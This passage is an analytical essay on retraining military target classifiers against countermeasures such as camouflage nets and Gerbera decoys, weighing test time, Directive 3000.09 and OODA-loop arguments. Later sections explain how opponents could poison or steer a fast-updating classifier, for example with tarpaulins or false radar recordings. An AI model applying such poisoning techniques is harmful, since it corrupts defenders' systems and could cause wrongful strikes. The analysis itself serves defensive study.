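In one of these updates, the share of images that an attacker could alter to cause an error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%. The update protected 7.2% of the images but made another 6.3% newly vulnerable. If the same thing happened with camouflage, the defender's average score would improve slightly, but crews could reuse some covers that had stopped working a year earlier.

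Angioni and colleagues compared three remedies on the ten updates with the most lost robustness:

- Positive-congruent training penalises the new model for departing from the old one's correct answers. It reduced errors on ordinary images, but alterations succeeded on 15 percentage points more images on average. In the worst case the share went from 41% to 84%.
- Positive-congruent adversarial training applies the same penalty to altered images. Alterations still succeeded on 4.4 points more images.
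- Robustness-congruent adversarial training, the researchers' own method, keeps the new model close to the old one only where the old one had withstood the alteration. Overall robustness barely changed, and the share of newly broken images fell from about 4.9% to 4.7%.

The third method avoids the damage that the other two cause, but its 0.2-point reduction leaves nearly all of the original problem. The tests also used tiny pixel changes to small pictures, and the kinds of objects the models had to recognise stayed the same.

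Malware detection is a closer match for a war, because the attackers keep changing their programs. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, updated detectors with three months of new apps at a time and found that up to 3–6% of malware slipped through after an update although the previous version had caught it. This happened even with methods that kept average performance high. On apps from 2014 to 2018, three ways of updating gave these results for past and current malware:

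| Training data and method | Malware newly missed per update | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 2.9% | 84.9% |
| New apps, with a penalty for breaking correct answers | 1.8% | 81.3% |
| All apps collected so far | 0.5% | 92.3% |

The penalty reduced the regressions but also made the detector miss more malware overall. Training on everything was better on both counts.

A detector retrained only on recent malware can forget older malware, which attackers can then reuse. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes these as "retrograde" attacks. On a year of Windows programs, monthly training on new data alone gave an average accuracy of 93.1%, compared with 96.4% for training on all the data. Adding 200,000 well-chosen old samples to the new data raised accuracy to 96.0%, while adding 1,000 raised it only to 93.7%.

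Antivirus companies receive around 450,000 new malicious programs a day, so they have to choose which samples to keep. A drone developer with a few thousand labelled frames of each net type can keep them all and retrain on the full set every time. Retraining is a small part of the update latency, so the extra computing hours are probably worth it.

Retraining is particularly risky when it adds new categories. When Ghiani and colleagues taught a model to recognise 100 families of malware, ten at a time, newly wrong answers, known as negative flips, reached 19% in the worst case. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) also identifies added categories as the most likely cause of negative flips, and reports that protecting the old categories can leave the model undertrained on the new ones. An air-defence model that learns to recognise a new decoy could therefore become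 worse at recognising the armed drone that the decoy copies.

The defender can't easily tell in advance which cases an update will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a warning sign in language models that would work across tasks and found none. It is safer to test each new model on the old cases before release.

The old model is sometimes still the better choice. In an example from Samsinger and colleagues, hardening an image classifier lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. The hardened version gets more answers right overall only if at least about 17% of the pictures are altered. If crews have put nets on 5% of their vehicles, an update that finds netted vehicles but misses more bare ones could reduce total detections.

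### When the readings overlap

Retraining can't help a classifier distinguish two kinds of target that produce the same sensor readings. Suppose a sensor gives one number for each drone, and decoys and armed drones are equally common. The readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for decoys and *d* for armed drones.

For any reading, the classifier makes the fewest errors by choosing the kind of drone more likely to produce it. The two bell curves cross halfway between their centres, so the best rule is to call everything above *d*/2 armed. An armed drone escapes if its reading is more than *d*/2 below average for its kind, and a decoy causes a false alarm if its reading is more than *d*/2 above. Each has the same probability, so:

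lowest possible error = Φ(−*d*/2)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The last column below is for a defender who lowers the threshold to catch 95% of armed drones, because missing a warhead is worse than wasting a shot.

| Separation *d* | Lowest possible error | Decoys called armed when the defender catches 95% of armed drones |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 1% |
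| 2 | 16% | 36% |
| 1 | 31% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 87% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% |

Retraining can bring a poor model closer to the limit but not past it. If a countermeasure reduces *d* from 2 to 0.5, a perfectly retrained model will still be wrong 40% of the time. Real sensors produce many measurements, which needn't follow a normal distribution, but overlapping readings always impose a minimum error rate.

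A second sensor can reduce the minimum error rate. If two sensors give independent readings with separations *d*₁ and *d*₂, their combined separation is √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²). Adding a microphone with a separation of 2 to a radar with 0.5 gives 2.06, which cuts the minimum error rate from 40% to 15%. Sixteen independent readings from the same radar would do about as well, but repeated readings help only if the overlap comes from random noise, not if a particular decoy reflects as much radar energy as an armed drone.

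### Gerbera decoys

Russia's Gerbera decoys come close to this. They are smaller than the armed Geran-2 but carry devices that strengthen their radar reflection, according to a weapons researcher quoted by CEPA. In November 2024 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman described an incoming drone as "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude (Associated Press' *Operation False Target*). A soldier who had shot down about a dozen drones said that crews learned only afterwards which kind they had hit, because the difference was inside the drone.

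Nobody has published a value of *d* for these radars, so it isn't clear how close it is to zero. Other measurements could increase the separation. Samuel Bendett of CNA told CEPA that AI could eventually separate decoys from real drones by their size, motor sound and flight pattern. Measuring size and sound requires cameras and microphones near the drone's path.

The decoys have also changed. Militarnyi's *Range of Up to 1,200 km* (2026) reports on a Gerbera-2 that Ukrainian military intelligence took apart. It had a 10 kg warhead, and its engine was essentially half of a Geran-2 engine. The smaller engine probably sounds different, so a microphone might well distinguish a Gerbera-2 from a Geran-2, but it would be much less useful for telling an armed Gerbera-2 from an unarmed one. A model trained when Gerberas were considered harmless would now be dangerous, because it would label armed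 ones harmless even if it recognised every airframe correctly.

The other remedy is an interceptor so cheap that the defender doesn't need to know which drones are armed. Geran-2 attacks were using up expensive missiles faster than Ukraine could sustain, and RUSI describes the rush to find cheaper ways to stop them. In 2024 the factory making both types of drone produced about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day, according to Associated Press. Suppose that incoming drones match that ratio, so one in five is armed, that an armed drone does $500,000 of damage if it gets through, and that every shot hits.

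If shooting at an unidentified drone prevents $100,000 of damage on average, a $300,000 missile is worth firing only at a drone known to be armed, so a good classifier is valuable. A $5,000 interceptor is worth firing at every drone, and a perfect classifier would save only $4,000 per drone. The damage and interceptor prices are invented. The calculation also leaves out lives, and counting them would strengthen the case for shooting at everything. A classifier could still matter when drones outnumber interceptors.

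### What a countermeasure costs the opponent

A retrained model doesn't have to defeat a countermeasure completely, because the countermeasure also costs the opponent weight, range or effort. An insulating cover that hides an engine's heat, for example, also traps it. In the game that Samsinger and colleagues analyse, using a countermeasure pays only if:

success rate > (cost of use + penalty for failure) / (gain from success + penalty for failure)

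The net succeeds when it hides a vehicle that the model would otherwise have found. If hiding a vehicle is worth 10 units to the opponent, the net costs 4 and failure has no extra penalty, the net is worth using only if it succeeds more than 40% of the time. An update that cuts its success rate from 80% to 30% therefore makes it not worth using. The update would fail a strict standard that requires finding all of those vehicles, since three in ten still escape, but a rational opponent would stop using the net or switch to something heavier.

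Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika, a file-type classifier Google uses in Gmail, hard enough to fool that it was no longer the weakest part of the system. Attackers originally needed to change 13 bytes to succeed 90% of the time. The new defence scrambles the model's input with a secret key, and well-equipped attackers who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that bytes are a poor measure of effort, because a determined attacker can change more of them. The argument may be stronger for vehicles, because extra nets add weight.

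The defender can also release less often if countermeasures take more resources. In the earlier timing example, the opponent sees each release and needs two weeks to respond. If the opponent needed four weeks of control instead of two to justify a countermeasure, the defender could release about every six weeks instead of every four and still deter the opponent.

Decoys are useful only while they are much cheaper than the real thing. Army Recognition reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate, not independently confirmed, that a Gerbera decoy costs $500 to $2,000. *Russian Drone Warfare* (Black, 2025) cites $35,000 for an armed Geran-2. At those prices, Russia could build between 17 and 70 decoys for the price of one armed drone. Espreso describes Russian efforts to imitate sound, heat and appearance as well as radar reflections while keeping production cheap. If a defender's use of microphones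 and thermal cameras pushed the price of a convincing decoy to $10,000, Russia would get only three or four per armed drone, even if the decoys still fooled the classifier every time.

Ukraine's fake Patriot launchers need only moderate detail because Russia has to rely on low-resolution video from cheap drones, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Better cameras would force Ukraine to build more elaborate decoys, but retraining a classifier on the same low-resolution video would put much less pressure on Ukraine to do so.

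Forcing an opponent into a costlier countermeasure helps the defender only if the opponent can't afford enough of it. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Ukraine's cheap interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May 2026. Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which presumably cost more than propeller-driven ones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that Ukraine intercepted fell.

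## How long to test a retrained model before releasing it

Retraining can leave the old weakness in place or bring back errors that an earlier version had fixed, and testing gives the defender a chance to find these problems before release. Testing is also the easiest stage of an update to shorten. A commander can simply order a six-day test cut to one day, while faster labelling requires more analysts and faster distribution requires better links.

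Mistakes do more damage to the defender than to the opponent. A tank crew can hang a new kind of net on one vehicle, and if the net fails, the army loses one tank. A defender who loads a bad model onto 2,000 drones gives all of them the same fault. They might all miss tanks that the old model found, or all attack a common type of farm tractor.

### The best test time

Suppose each week of delay costs *s*, because the countermeasure keeps working, and a faulty release costs *f*. The chance of a fault starts at *p*, and testing reduces it to *pe*<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup> after *t* weeks. The time constant *k* is how long testing takes to find 63% of the faults that remain. The expected total cost is:

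*st* + *fpe*<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>

Another day of testing is worthwhile as long as it prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. The two are equal when *s* = (*fp*/*k*)*e*<sup>−*t*/*k*</sup>, which gives:

best test time = *k* × ln(*fp*/(*ks*))

With *s* = 2, *f* = 50, *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 1 week, the best testing time is ln 5, or about 1.6 weeks. The expected loss is then 5.2, compared with 10 for releasing the model untested and 8.2 for testing it for four weeks.

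Urgency shortens the test:

| Cost of a week's delay | Best test time | Chance of a fault at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 weeks | 2% |
| 2 | 1.6 weeks | 4% |
| 5 | 5 days | 10% |
| 10 or more | None | 20% |

The chance of a fault at release is *ks*/*f* whenever any testing is worthwhile, so it doesn't depend on how risky the update looked at the start. A riskier update needs a longer test to reach the same final risk.

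Shortening a test may do little to increase the share of time that a model works. In the 50-day example, halving the six-day test reduces the latency by 6% but raises the chance of a fault from 8.5% to 13%, using the same *p* and *k*. If a faulty release delays the defender by another full latency and opponents need 30 days to adapt, the model works 35.4% of the time with the longer test and 35.7% with the shorter one. These figures don't include the harm that faulty models do.

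The hardest number to estimate is *f*, because it has to be in the same units as *s*. If *s* is in lost drones, someone has to decide how many lost drones are equivalent to a strike on a civilian bus. Raising *f* from 50 to 500 lengthens the best test from 1.6 weeks to 3.9. The loss from delay also changes over time. It is small while only a few vehicles have the new net, so that is a good time to test.

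The formula assumes that enough testing would find every fault. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* warns that comprehensive testing is very hard because learned models often respond chaotically to small changes in their input. If half of the faults are undetectable by testing, the best test time falls to 0.9 weeks because there are fewer faults to find, but the chance of a fault at release rises from 4% to 14%.

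### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main U.S. policy on testing these weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further help from an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also covers a model that only points out possible targets, if the model is part of a weapon system. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms.

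The directive has no separate rule for learned behaviour. After initial operational testing, "any further changes to the system" must go through appropriate verification and testing, and a retrained model is presumably such a change. The tests must show that critical safety features haven't got worse and identify any new operating states. The armed services must also test changes against the directive's general standard, which includes working as expected against opponents who use realistic countermeasures. The directive sets no minimum test time or pass mark.

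Some changes also need approval from the top of the department. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so "substantially" that it falls outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially". Retraining on pictures of netted tanks would probably stay within an approval that anticipated camouflage, but teaching the model to attack a new kind of vehicle might not. Developers therefore have reason to seek broad approval at the start.

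Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by drones and other equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. The exemptions and the waiver cover only the review, so the directive's section on testing still applies.

The directive also treats fast updates as a safety requirement. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Another provision calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, notes that this provision was new in the 2023 version and is often hard to meet with deep neural networks. An engineer can read a changed entry in a signal library, but has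 to run a retrained network on many cases to see what changed.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the senior review into law and set criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could help developers estimate *p* from experience. It would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that these weapons work against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request this year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

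### Authority to operate

Software usually also needs an authority to operate, which is an official's permission to run it on a military system after a security review. This review is mainly about whether someone could break into the software, so passing it doesn't show that a model can find a tank covered with netting.

A first authorization can take six months to three years, according to a working group's playbook cited by FedTech (2025). With *s* = 2, a six-month wait gives a loss of 52, slightly more than the loss from a release that is certain to be faulty. Patt told Congress in 2024 that the problem repeats because one part of the military often doesn't accept another's authorization. A small update to an authorized system may need much less review, but a new supplier with a better model could face the full wait.

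Patt's remedy was continuous authorization, in which officials monitor the software and the process that produces it instead of starting a new review each time. This is now official policy. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, directs officials to accept standard security evidence from other parts of the department. It describes testing as continuous, "not final gates", and bases fielding decisions on risk. It still requires operational testing and periodic independent security tests.

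The same instruction sets rules for AI that helps write software. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Units must also check a model's performance before deployment and keep monitoring it in use.

The test organisations may not be able to work this way. *Test Design Policies and Practices* (Beyrodt, 2023), a set of slides by a test design director, stated that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable" and proposed checking for regressions during follow-on tests. Automation has improved since then, but a smaller operational test office would make continuous testing harder.

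### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The strongest official push for speed is the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January. In it, the Department of War (2026) says it wants to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding in areas including authorities to operate, testing and certification. It also wants to release updates faster than the enemy can adapt, and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

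The memo's best-known deadline requires the department to be able to deploy AI vendors' latest models within 30 days of their public release. It doesn't apply to a vision model that a military retrains on its own footage, because that model has no public release. The memo sets no maximum test time for such a model.

The part of the memo most relevant to testing is a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that aren't in a statute. The memo doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, but the directive is department policy rather than statute. The memo's wording might therefore allow the board to waive parts of it, including testing rules that the directive's own waiver doesn't cover. The board couldn't waive operational testing that federal law requires. If Congress passed the Senate committee's language, the board couldn't waive the senior review either.

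The pressure to move quickly has continued since January. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of AI. In November, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo aimed at shortening approvals for counter-drone weapons.

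### Ways to test faster

A defender who finds faults faster can spend less time on testing without accepting more risk. In the main example, halving *k*, so that each day of testing finds more faults, shortens the best testing period from 11 days to 8 and halves the chance of a fault at release to 2%. It helps to involve testers while engineers are still building the model, as a Department of Defense testing guidebook (2025) recommends.

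**Ranking changes by risk.** The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing uses its Mission Data Risk Matrix when weighing shorter reviews of signal libraries. The matrix is the core of a wartime process, Agile Integrated Reprogramming. Aronson reports that a squadron had tried the process at exercises from Black Flag 22-1 to Red Flag 23-1. It was still under evaluation then, and Aronson gives no error rates or time savings.

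For a vision model, such a matrix could set a different test time for each kind of update, as the test-time formula illustrates. Suppose the chance of a serious fault is 5% for a small change to the alarm threshold, 20% for retraining on new nets, and 50% for adding a new kind of target. With the other numbers unchanged, the best test times are 1.6, 11 and 18 days. A defender that tested every update for 11 days would test the threshold change for more than a week too long and the new target too little.

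Computers can replay thousands of stored images through a new model overnight and list its new errors. If the model makes no errors on *n* independent pictures of civilian trucks, its true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The defender needs about 300 pictures without an error to rule out a 1% error rate, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Frames of the same truck aren't independent, so a thousand of them don't count as a thousand pictures. A replay also can't test the model against a countermeasure that nobody has recorded yet.

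**Trying the model on a few drones.** Suppose the defender replaces the last week of laboratory testing with a week's trial on a tenth of its drones. Those drones get the fix a week early, which saves 0.2. But the model still has an 11% chance of a fault when the trial starts, and a fault on a tenth of the fleet causes harm of 5, so the expected harm is about 0.5. The trial is worthwhile only if it catches about 70% of the remaining faults, compared with 63% for another week in the laboratory. That seems achievable because a trial involves real crews, weather and opponents. A long trial also gives opponents time to capture a drone and start adapting before most of the fleet has the model.

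A silent trial avoids most of the harm. The new model runs alongside the old one, and the weapon acts only on the old model's answers. Lockheed Martin's F-35 test in February, in which the pilot saw both sets of identifications, came close to this. However, a small drone may not have enough computing power to run two models.

If each drone keeps a copy of the old model, crews can roll back to it without waiting for a new model to be distributed and loaded. If this halves *f*, the best test length falls from 11 days to about six. But rolling back restores the model that the opponent has already defeated, and it can't undo a strike. Somebody also has to notice the fault first, which may take weeks if the new model is missing tanks.

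### Models that would adapt on board

A more radical option is to let the weapon retrain itself during a mission, as cognitive electronic warfare aims to do. This would remove the human test stage and most of the transfer and distribution.

There seems to be no public account of a fielded U.S. weapon retraining its own target classifier in combat. In the F-35 test, engineers retrained the model on the ground between flights. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, also places retraining away from the weapon. Under the plan, regional computing centres would adapt models to local data, while portable data centres near the front would analyse drone footage and signals.

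Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban on-board learning, but its rule on testing changes is hard to apply to a model that changes on every flight. Testers could instead examine the learning procedure and limit what it can alter. For example, they might let an aircraft add new signals to a temporary list of suspected threats but not change which signals it treats as civilian. The aircraft could also test each new version on a small set of stored cases before using it, and return to the approved model after landing.

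On-board learning gives the opponent a new way to attack the classifier. If an aircraft learns from whatever signals it receives, an opponent could transmit misleading ones to mistrain it. A human analyst might notice that a supposed new radar appears only when American aircraft are nearby, but software with a few minutes to decide could miss this.

On-board adaptation will probably arrive first in jamming. A bad choice of jamming signal can leave an aircraft exposed, but it is less likely to kill civilians than a bad choice of target. The directive also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment from the senior review, and jamming a radar would seem to qualify. Demand for on-board adaptation is higher where communications are poor. The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a strategy for running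 AI on warships and with Marine units even when an opponent has cut their links, and units that are cut off can't receive updates from home.

### When speed is worth the risk

The case for speed is strongest when faults do little damage and are easy to notice. Stanley argues that cheap weapons and rapid iteration are coming to define modern war, as in Ukraine. If a bad model wastes some inexpensive drones and *f* is only 15, the best test length in the main example is three days. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) argues that the United States could overtake China through faster learning and "faster replacement of what does not work". That is plausible for an interceptor that visibly misses, but a defender can't quickly replace a failing model if the failures go unnoticed.

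The case for testing longer depends mostly on how many targets a faulty update could affect. Stanley says AI systems enabled U.S. forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in Operation Epic Fury and cut targeting times from days to seconds. A faulty update that misidentified 1% of 13,000 targets would put 130 wrong targets on the list. People might catch some of them, but they would have less time to check than they used to.

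Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the strategy for measuring success by how fast the military adopts technology rather than how reliable the technology is. This is slightly unfair, since the memo also calls for measures of mission impact. But the memo doesn't call for a count of faulty releases, and without one the department can't tell whether it has cut testing too far.

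The strategy's general claim that slowness is the bigger risk means that *ks* is large compared with *fp*. This may be true of a radar library on the second night of a war, when aircraft are being lost to a signal they can't identify. It is much less likely for a drone that picks its own targets near a town, where a week's delay means missing some vehicles but a fault could kill civilians.

In an emergency, commanders will see the harm from delay every day, while the harm from a fault is still hypothetical, so they can easily test too little. The naval strategy that The Decoder describes would set up an "AI War Council" to approve wartime changes to deployment rules in advance. A defender could likewise set test times for each kind of update before an emergency.

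## Whether being faster than the opponent's decision cycle is enough

Retraining a classifier quickly helps in many cases, but it isn't enough by itself and can even make the classifier worse. Hegseth's goal of releasing updates faster than an enemy can adapt resembles a much older idea from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel. Boyd described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. The popular version of his advice is to go through this OODA loop faster than the opponent, which for the owner of a classifier would mean retraining as often as possible.

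### From dogfights to software

Boyd published almost nothing and spread his ideas through briefings. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) collects his slides and transcripts of his talks. In a 1975 presentation, Boyd tried to explain why the F-16 prototype had easily beaten a rival aircraft when calculations had predicted a close contest. He argued that the F-16 could switch from one manoeuvre to another more quickly. He concluded that pilots should operate "at a faster tempo than our adversaries", which he said would confuse them. He extended this to war in general, and his last slide reads "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives".

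Boyd's later briefings were broader. In "Patterns of Conflict", which he finished in 1987, the strategic aim is to reduce the adversary's capacity to adapt while improving one's own, and rapidity is one of four qualities that help, alongside variety, harmony and initiative. His 1995 sketch of the loop centres on orientation, the experience, culture and analysis that people use to make sense of what they see. But the simple reading comes partly from Boyd himself. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a blog about his ideas, he was still describing the loop as four steps in a row in 1989.

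The argument for speed came up in March 2024, at the House hearing where Patt presented his figures from Ukraine. *Written Testimony of Dr. Richard M. Murray* (2024) quoted a 2019 study of military software that Murray had co-chaired for the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body. The study called speed and cycle time "the most important metrics for software" and argued that quick releases let developers find problems earlier and let American forces respond inside their adversaries' OODA loops.

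Murray also expected AI to shorten cycle times for both the United States and its adversaries. If both sides speed up equally, the share of time a classifier is effective doesn't change. Patt made a more careful claim at the hearing, that getting code quickly and robustly from a programmer to a working system is "a necessary condition for competition", which leaves open whether that is sufficient.

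### Three premises

Robinson, in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, summarises the usual argument: the faster side seizes the initiative, and the slower side ends up paralysed by disorientation and panic. Applied to classifiers, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The side that updates faster acts on a fresher picture of the battlefield.
2. The slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.
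3. The slower side's performance therefore keeps falling.

More frequent releases don't necessarily give the defender much newer information. In the 50-day example, footage takes 30 days to get from a drone's camera into a model that crews have loaded. If the defender starts a new model every week, and work on successive models overlaps, the newest footage used to train the current model is 30 to 37 days old, or 33.5 days on average. Starting one every day lowers the average to 30.5 days, a 9% reduction for seven times as many releases. A tank crew that changes its nets once a month may have more current information, because it knows the same day which vehicles survived.

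The slower side falls behind only if the faster side's updates change what the slower side should do. If a defender releases ten models in a row that all rely on a tank's outline, a crew whose net defeated the first has no reason to change it, even if the crew never learns about the other nine. The slower side can also choose a strategy that works equally well however fast the other side reacts. A defender with a secret half-and-half mix of heat and shape models detects 50% of vehicles whether crews change their covers once a year or once an hour.

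The claim that the opponent's performance keeps falling is the weakest of the three for classifiers. In a dogfight, small delays add up because each manoeuvre starts from the position where the last one ended. A pilot who loses half a second in every turn is five seconds behind after ten turns. But if opponents take 14 days to defeat each new model and the defender takes two days to correct it, the model works for 14 days out of 16 in every cycle, so the opponent does badly but no worse over time.

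Performance could still keep falling if each failure made the next response harder. Boyd expected a rapid series of threats to cause doubt, mistrust and panic among people until their organisation collapsed. A neural network doesn't panic, but operators who have watched it attack three decoys in a row may stop using it, and a corrected model won't help them if they don't use it.

### Boyd's critics and defenders

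TaoSecurity's *Brainwashed by The Cult of the Quick* (2014) quotes a 2001 article by Thomas Hughes, who complained that the Pentagon's "single-minded view of speed" left American forces poorly prepared for the range of enemies they might face. Brown and Osinga's book summarises other critics. J. P. Storr denied that OODA loops exist, because real military organisations make many decisions at once. James Hasik objected to Boyd's use of ideas from physics and mathematics to explain human conflict.

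Osinga, who wrote the book's introduction, answers that these critics mostly attack the simplified loop. Boyd described many loops running at once at different levels of command, and he valued changes of tempo as well as speed. This is a fair defence of Boyd, but it doesn't support the claim that cycle time is the most important metric. The fuller theory is also harder to test, because its defenders could always blame a faster side's defeat on a lack of variety or harmony. Osinga acknowledges that Boyd never tested the loop as a hypothesis and chose his historical examples selectively.

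Daniels (2021) argues in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that a side can go through its own loop so quickly that its decisions lose touch with what the adversary is doing, when it would do better to wait for the moment of greatest advantage. This objection applies more directly to classifiers. For example, if a defender released four models in a month when the opposing crews changed nothing, each release would risk new errors without addressing any new countermeasure.

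Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* defends Boyd with a hypothetical contest. Side B has faster decision cycles, but side A keeps the initiative because it can follow B's thinking and B can't follow A's. A tank crew facing drones is often in A's position, because it can see which vehicles the drones miss.

For a classifier, orientation corresponds roughly to choosing the categories and labels. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, Raska (2025) warns that handing orientation to opaque models trained on historical data may speed up sense-making but add new confusion. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson argues more broadly that AI can't reliably replace humans in understanding the strategic environment.

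AI has improved so much since 2022 that Johnson's claim may not hold for long. Raska's worry is harder to dismiss for a small classifier that learns only from its labels. If analysts label every Gerbera a decoy, hourly retraining will reinforce the mistake.

### Updating faster than the evidence arrives

Suppose a radar's owner slowly shifts its frequency, and the defender estimates the current frequency by averaging recent recordings. Each recording has noise with variance *v*, analysts label *m* recordings a week, and the true frequency drifts by *r* a week. If the defender averages the last *w* weeks, there are two sources of error:

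- noise adds *v*/(*mw*), because the average covers *mw* recordings
- drift adds (*rw*/2)², because the average reflects the frequency in the middle of the window, *w*/2 weeks ago

The expected squared error is therefore about:

*v*/(*mw*) + (*rw*/2)²

A longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate more out of date. The total is lowest when −*v*/(*mw*²) + *r*²*w*/2 = 0, which gives:

best window = ∛(2*v*/(*mr*²))

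With *v* = 1, *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.1, the best window is the cube root of 2, or about 1.3 weeks.

| Window | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0700 | 0.0001 | 0.0701 |
| 1.3 weeks | 0.0079 | 0.0040 | 0.0119 |
| 4 weeks | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |

A defender who uses only the last day's recordings has almost six times the error of one who uses the best window, and does worse than one who averages a whole month of recordings.

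The defender can still release a new file every day, as long as each one draws on about nine days of recordings. The average error over the life of a file, ignoring labelling and loading time, is 0.0215 with weekly releases, 0.0129 with daily ones and 0.0119 with hourly ones. Switching from weekly to daily releases therefore removes 40% of the error, while hourly releases remove only 7% of the rest.

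At that point, extra labels would help far more than extra releases. Eight times as many labelled recordings would halve the best window and cut the error to a quarter. If analysts could label only five recordings a week, the best window would be 3.4 weeks, and the error would be more than seven times as large as with 100 a week.

This trade-off applies when old data has become misleading, as with a radar's frequency or the share of Gerberas that carry warheads. Old pictures of bare tanks are still correct, so a vision model's owner should keep them. The formula also assumes steady drift. If the radar jumps to a new frequency overnight, a nine-day average will be partly wrong for nine days. A defender who knows the date of the jump should discard all earlier recordings, although the first day's estimate would then rest on only about 14.

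### Steering a fast updater

When a defender reacts quickly and predictably, the opponent can partly choose the reaction. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together. The pricing algorithm detected a shortage and raised fares, and the drivers logged back on to collect the higher fares. Fast pricing made this profitable, because if the company had set fares once a month, the drivers might have had to stay offline for weeks.

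Suppose tank crews have covers that can fake either heat or shape, and the defender retrains every week to rely on whichever cue would have worked better the week before. Crews fake shape in the first week, so the next model relies on heat, but by then the crews have switched to faking heat. The model after that relies on shape, but by then the crews are faking shape again. Every release after the first week detects only 20% of vehicles, even though both sides change equally often and the defender reads its data correctly. A defender that chose the cue each week by a secret coin toss would detect 50%.

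If the defender retrains every day and the crews can switch only once a week, the model is out of date one day in seven and average detection rises to 71%. But the crews choose which day to switch, and if they send 90% of the week's vehicles forward that day, the defender detects only 26% of the week's total.

An opponent could also plant false patterns for the next model to learn, which computer scientists call data poisoning. For example, crews might drape a bright tarpaulin over every tank for a few weeks, although this would make the tanks easier to find during that time. A model trained on that footage may rely on tarpaulins, because they are easier to spot than turrets. The crews could then move the tarpaulins to wrecks, which the model may mistake for tanks.

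Suppose the model learns the false pattern after one release interval *T*, and the defender needs another interval to correct it. The opponent loses *b* a week during the first interval and gains *g* a week during the second, and the tarpaulins cost *k*. The trick pays if:

(*g* − *b*)*T* > *k*

A shorter interval makes this condition harder to satisfy, so frequent updates protect the defender against everyday trickery. In an offensive, however, the opponent may need the model to fail on just one day. If it would gain *G* from that failure, the trick is worthwhile if *G* > *bT* + *k*. Frequent updates then help the opponent, because it has to expose its tanks for only a week instead of, say, three months.

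Short training windows also let an opponent distort an estimate with fewer false recordings. In the radar example, ten false recordings that are each three units too high would shift a nine-day average by 0.24, about twice its usual error. They would shift an eight-week average by only 0.04, though drift would already have made that average wrong by about 0.4. Using the median of the nine days instead would reduce the shift to about 0.11 but make the estimate noisier.

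There seems to be no public account of an army steering a classifier's retraining in this way. It would be harder than manipulating fares, because drivers can see the price on their phones, while crews have to infer from their losses what a model relies on. Commanders would also have to persuade hundreds of crews to make themselves easier to find. Still, Daniels lists poisoned information among the dangers of using AI where an adversary can interfere, and a combat drone gets most of its new training data from such places.

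The defender can partly protect itself by replaying old footage before releasing a new model. This would probably expose the tarpaulin trick, because the new model would miss plain tanks that the old one found. Varying the response also helps. Brown and Osinga's book describes the speed of the loop as something to vary, because it is also "a pattern one can give away".

### When another loop is slower

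Better information doesn't help a side that can't act on it, as Brown and Osinga also point out in their book. Suppose 200 armed drones arrive in one night and the defender has 80 interceptors that never miss. The old model recognises 120 of the drones and an updated one recognises 180. If neither model raises false alarms, the defender shoots down 80 drones either way, so updating the model faster doesn't stop any more of them.

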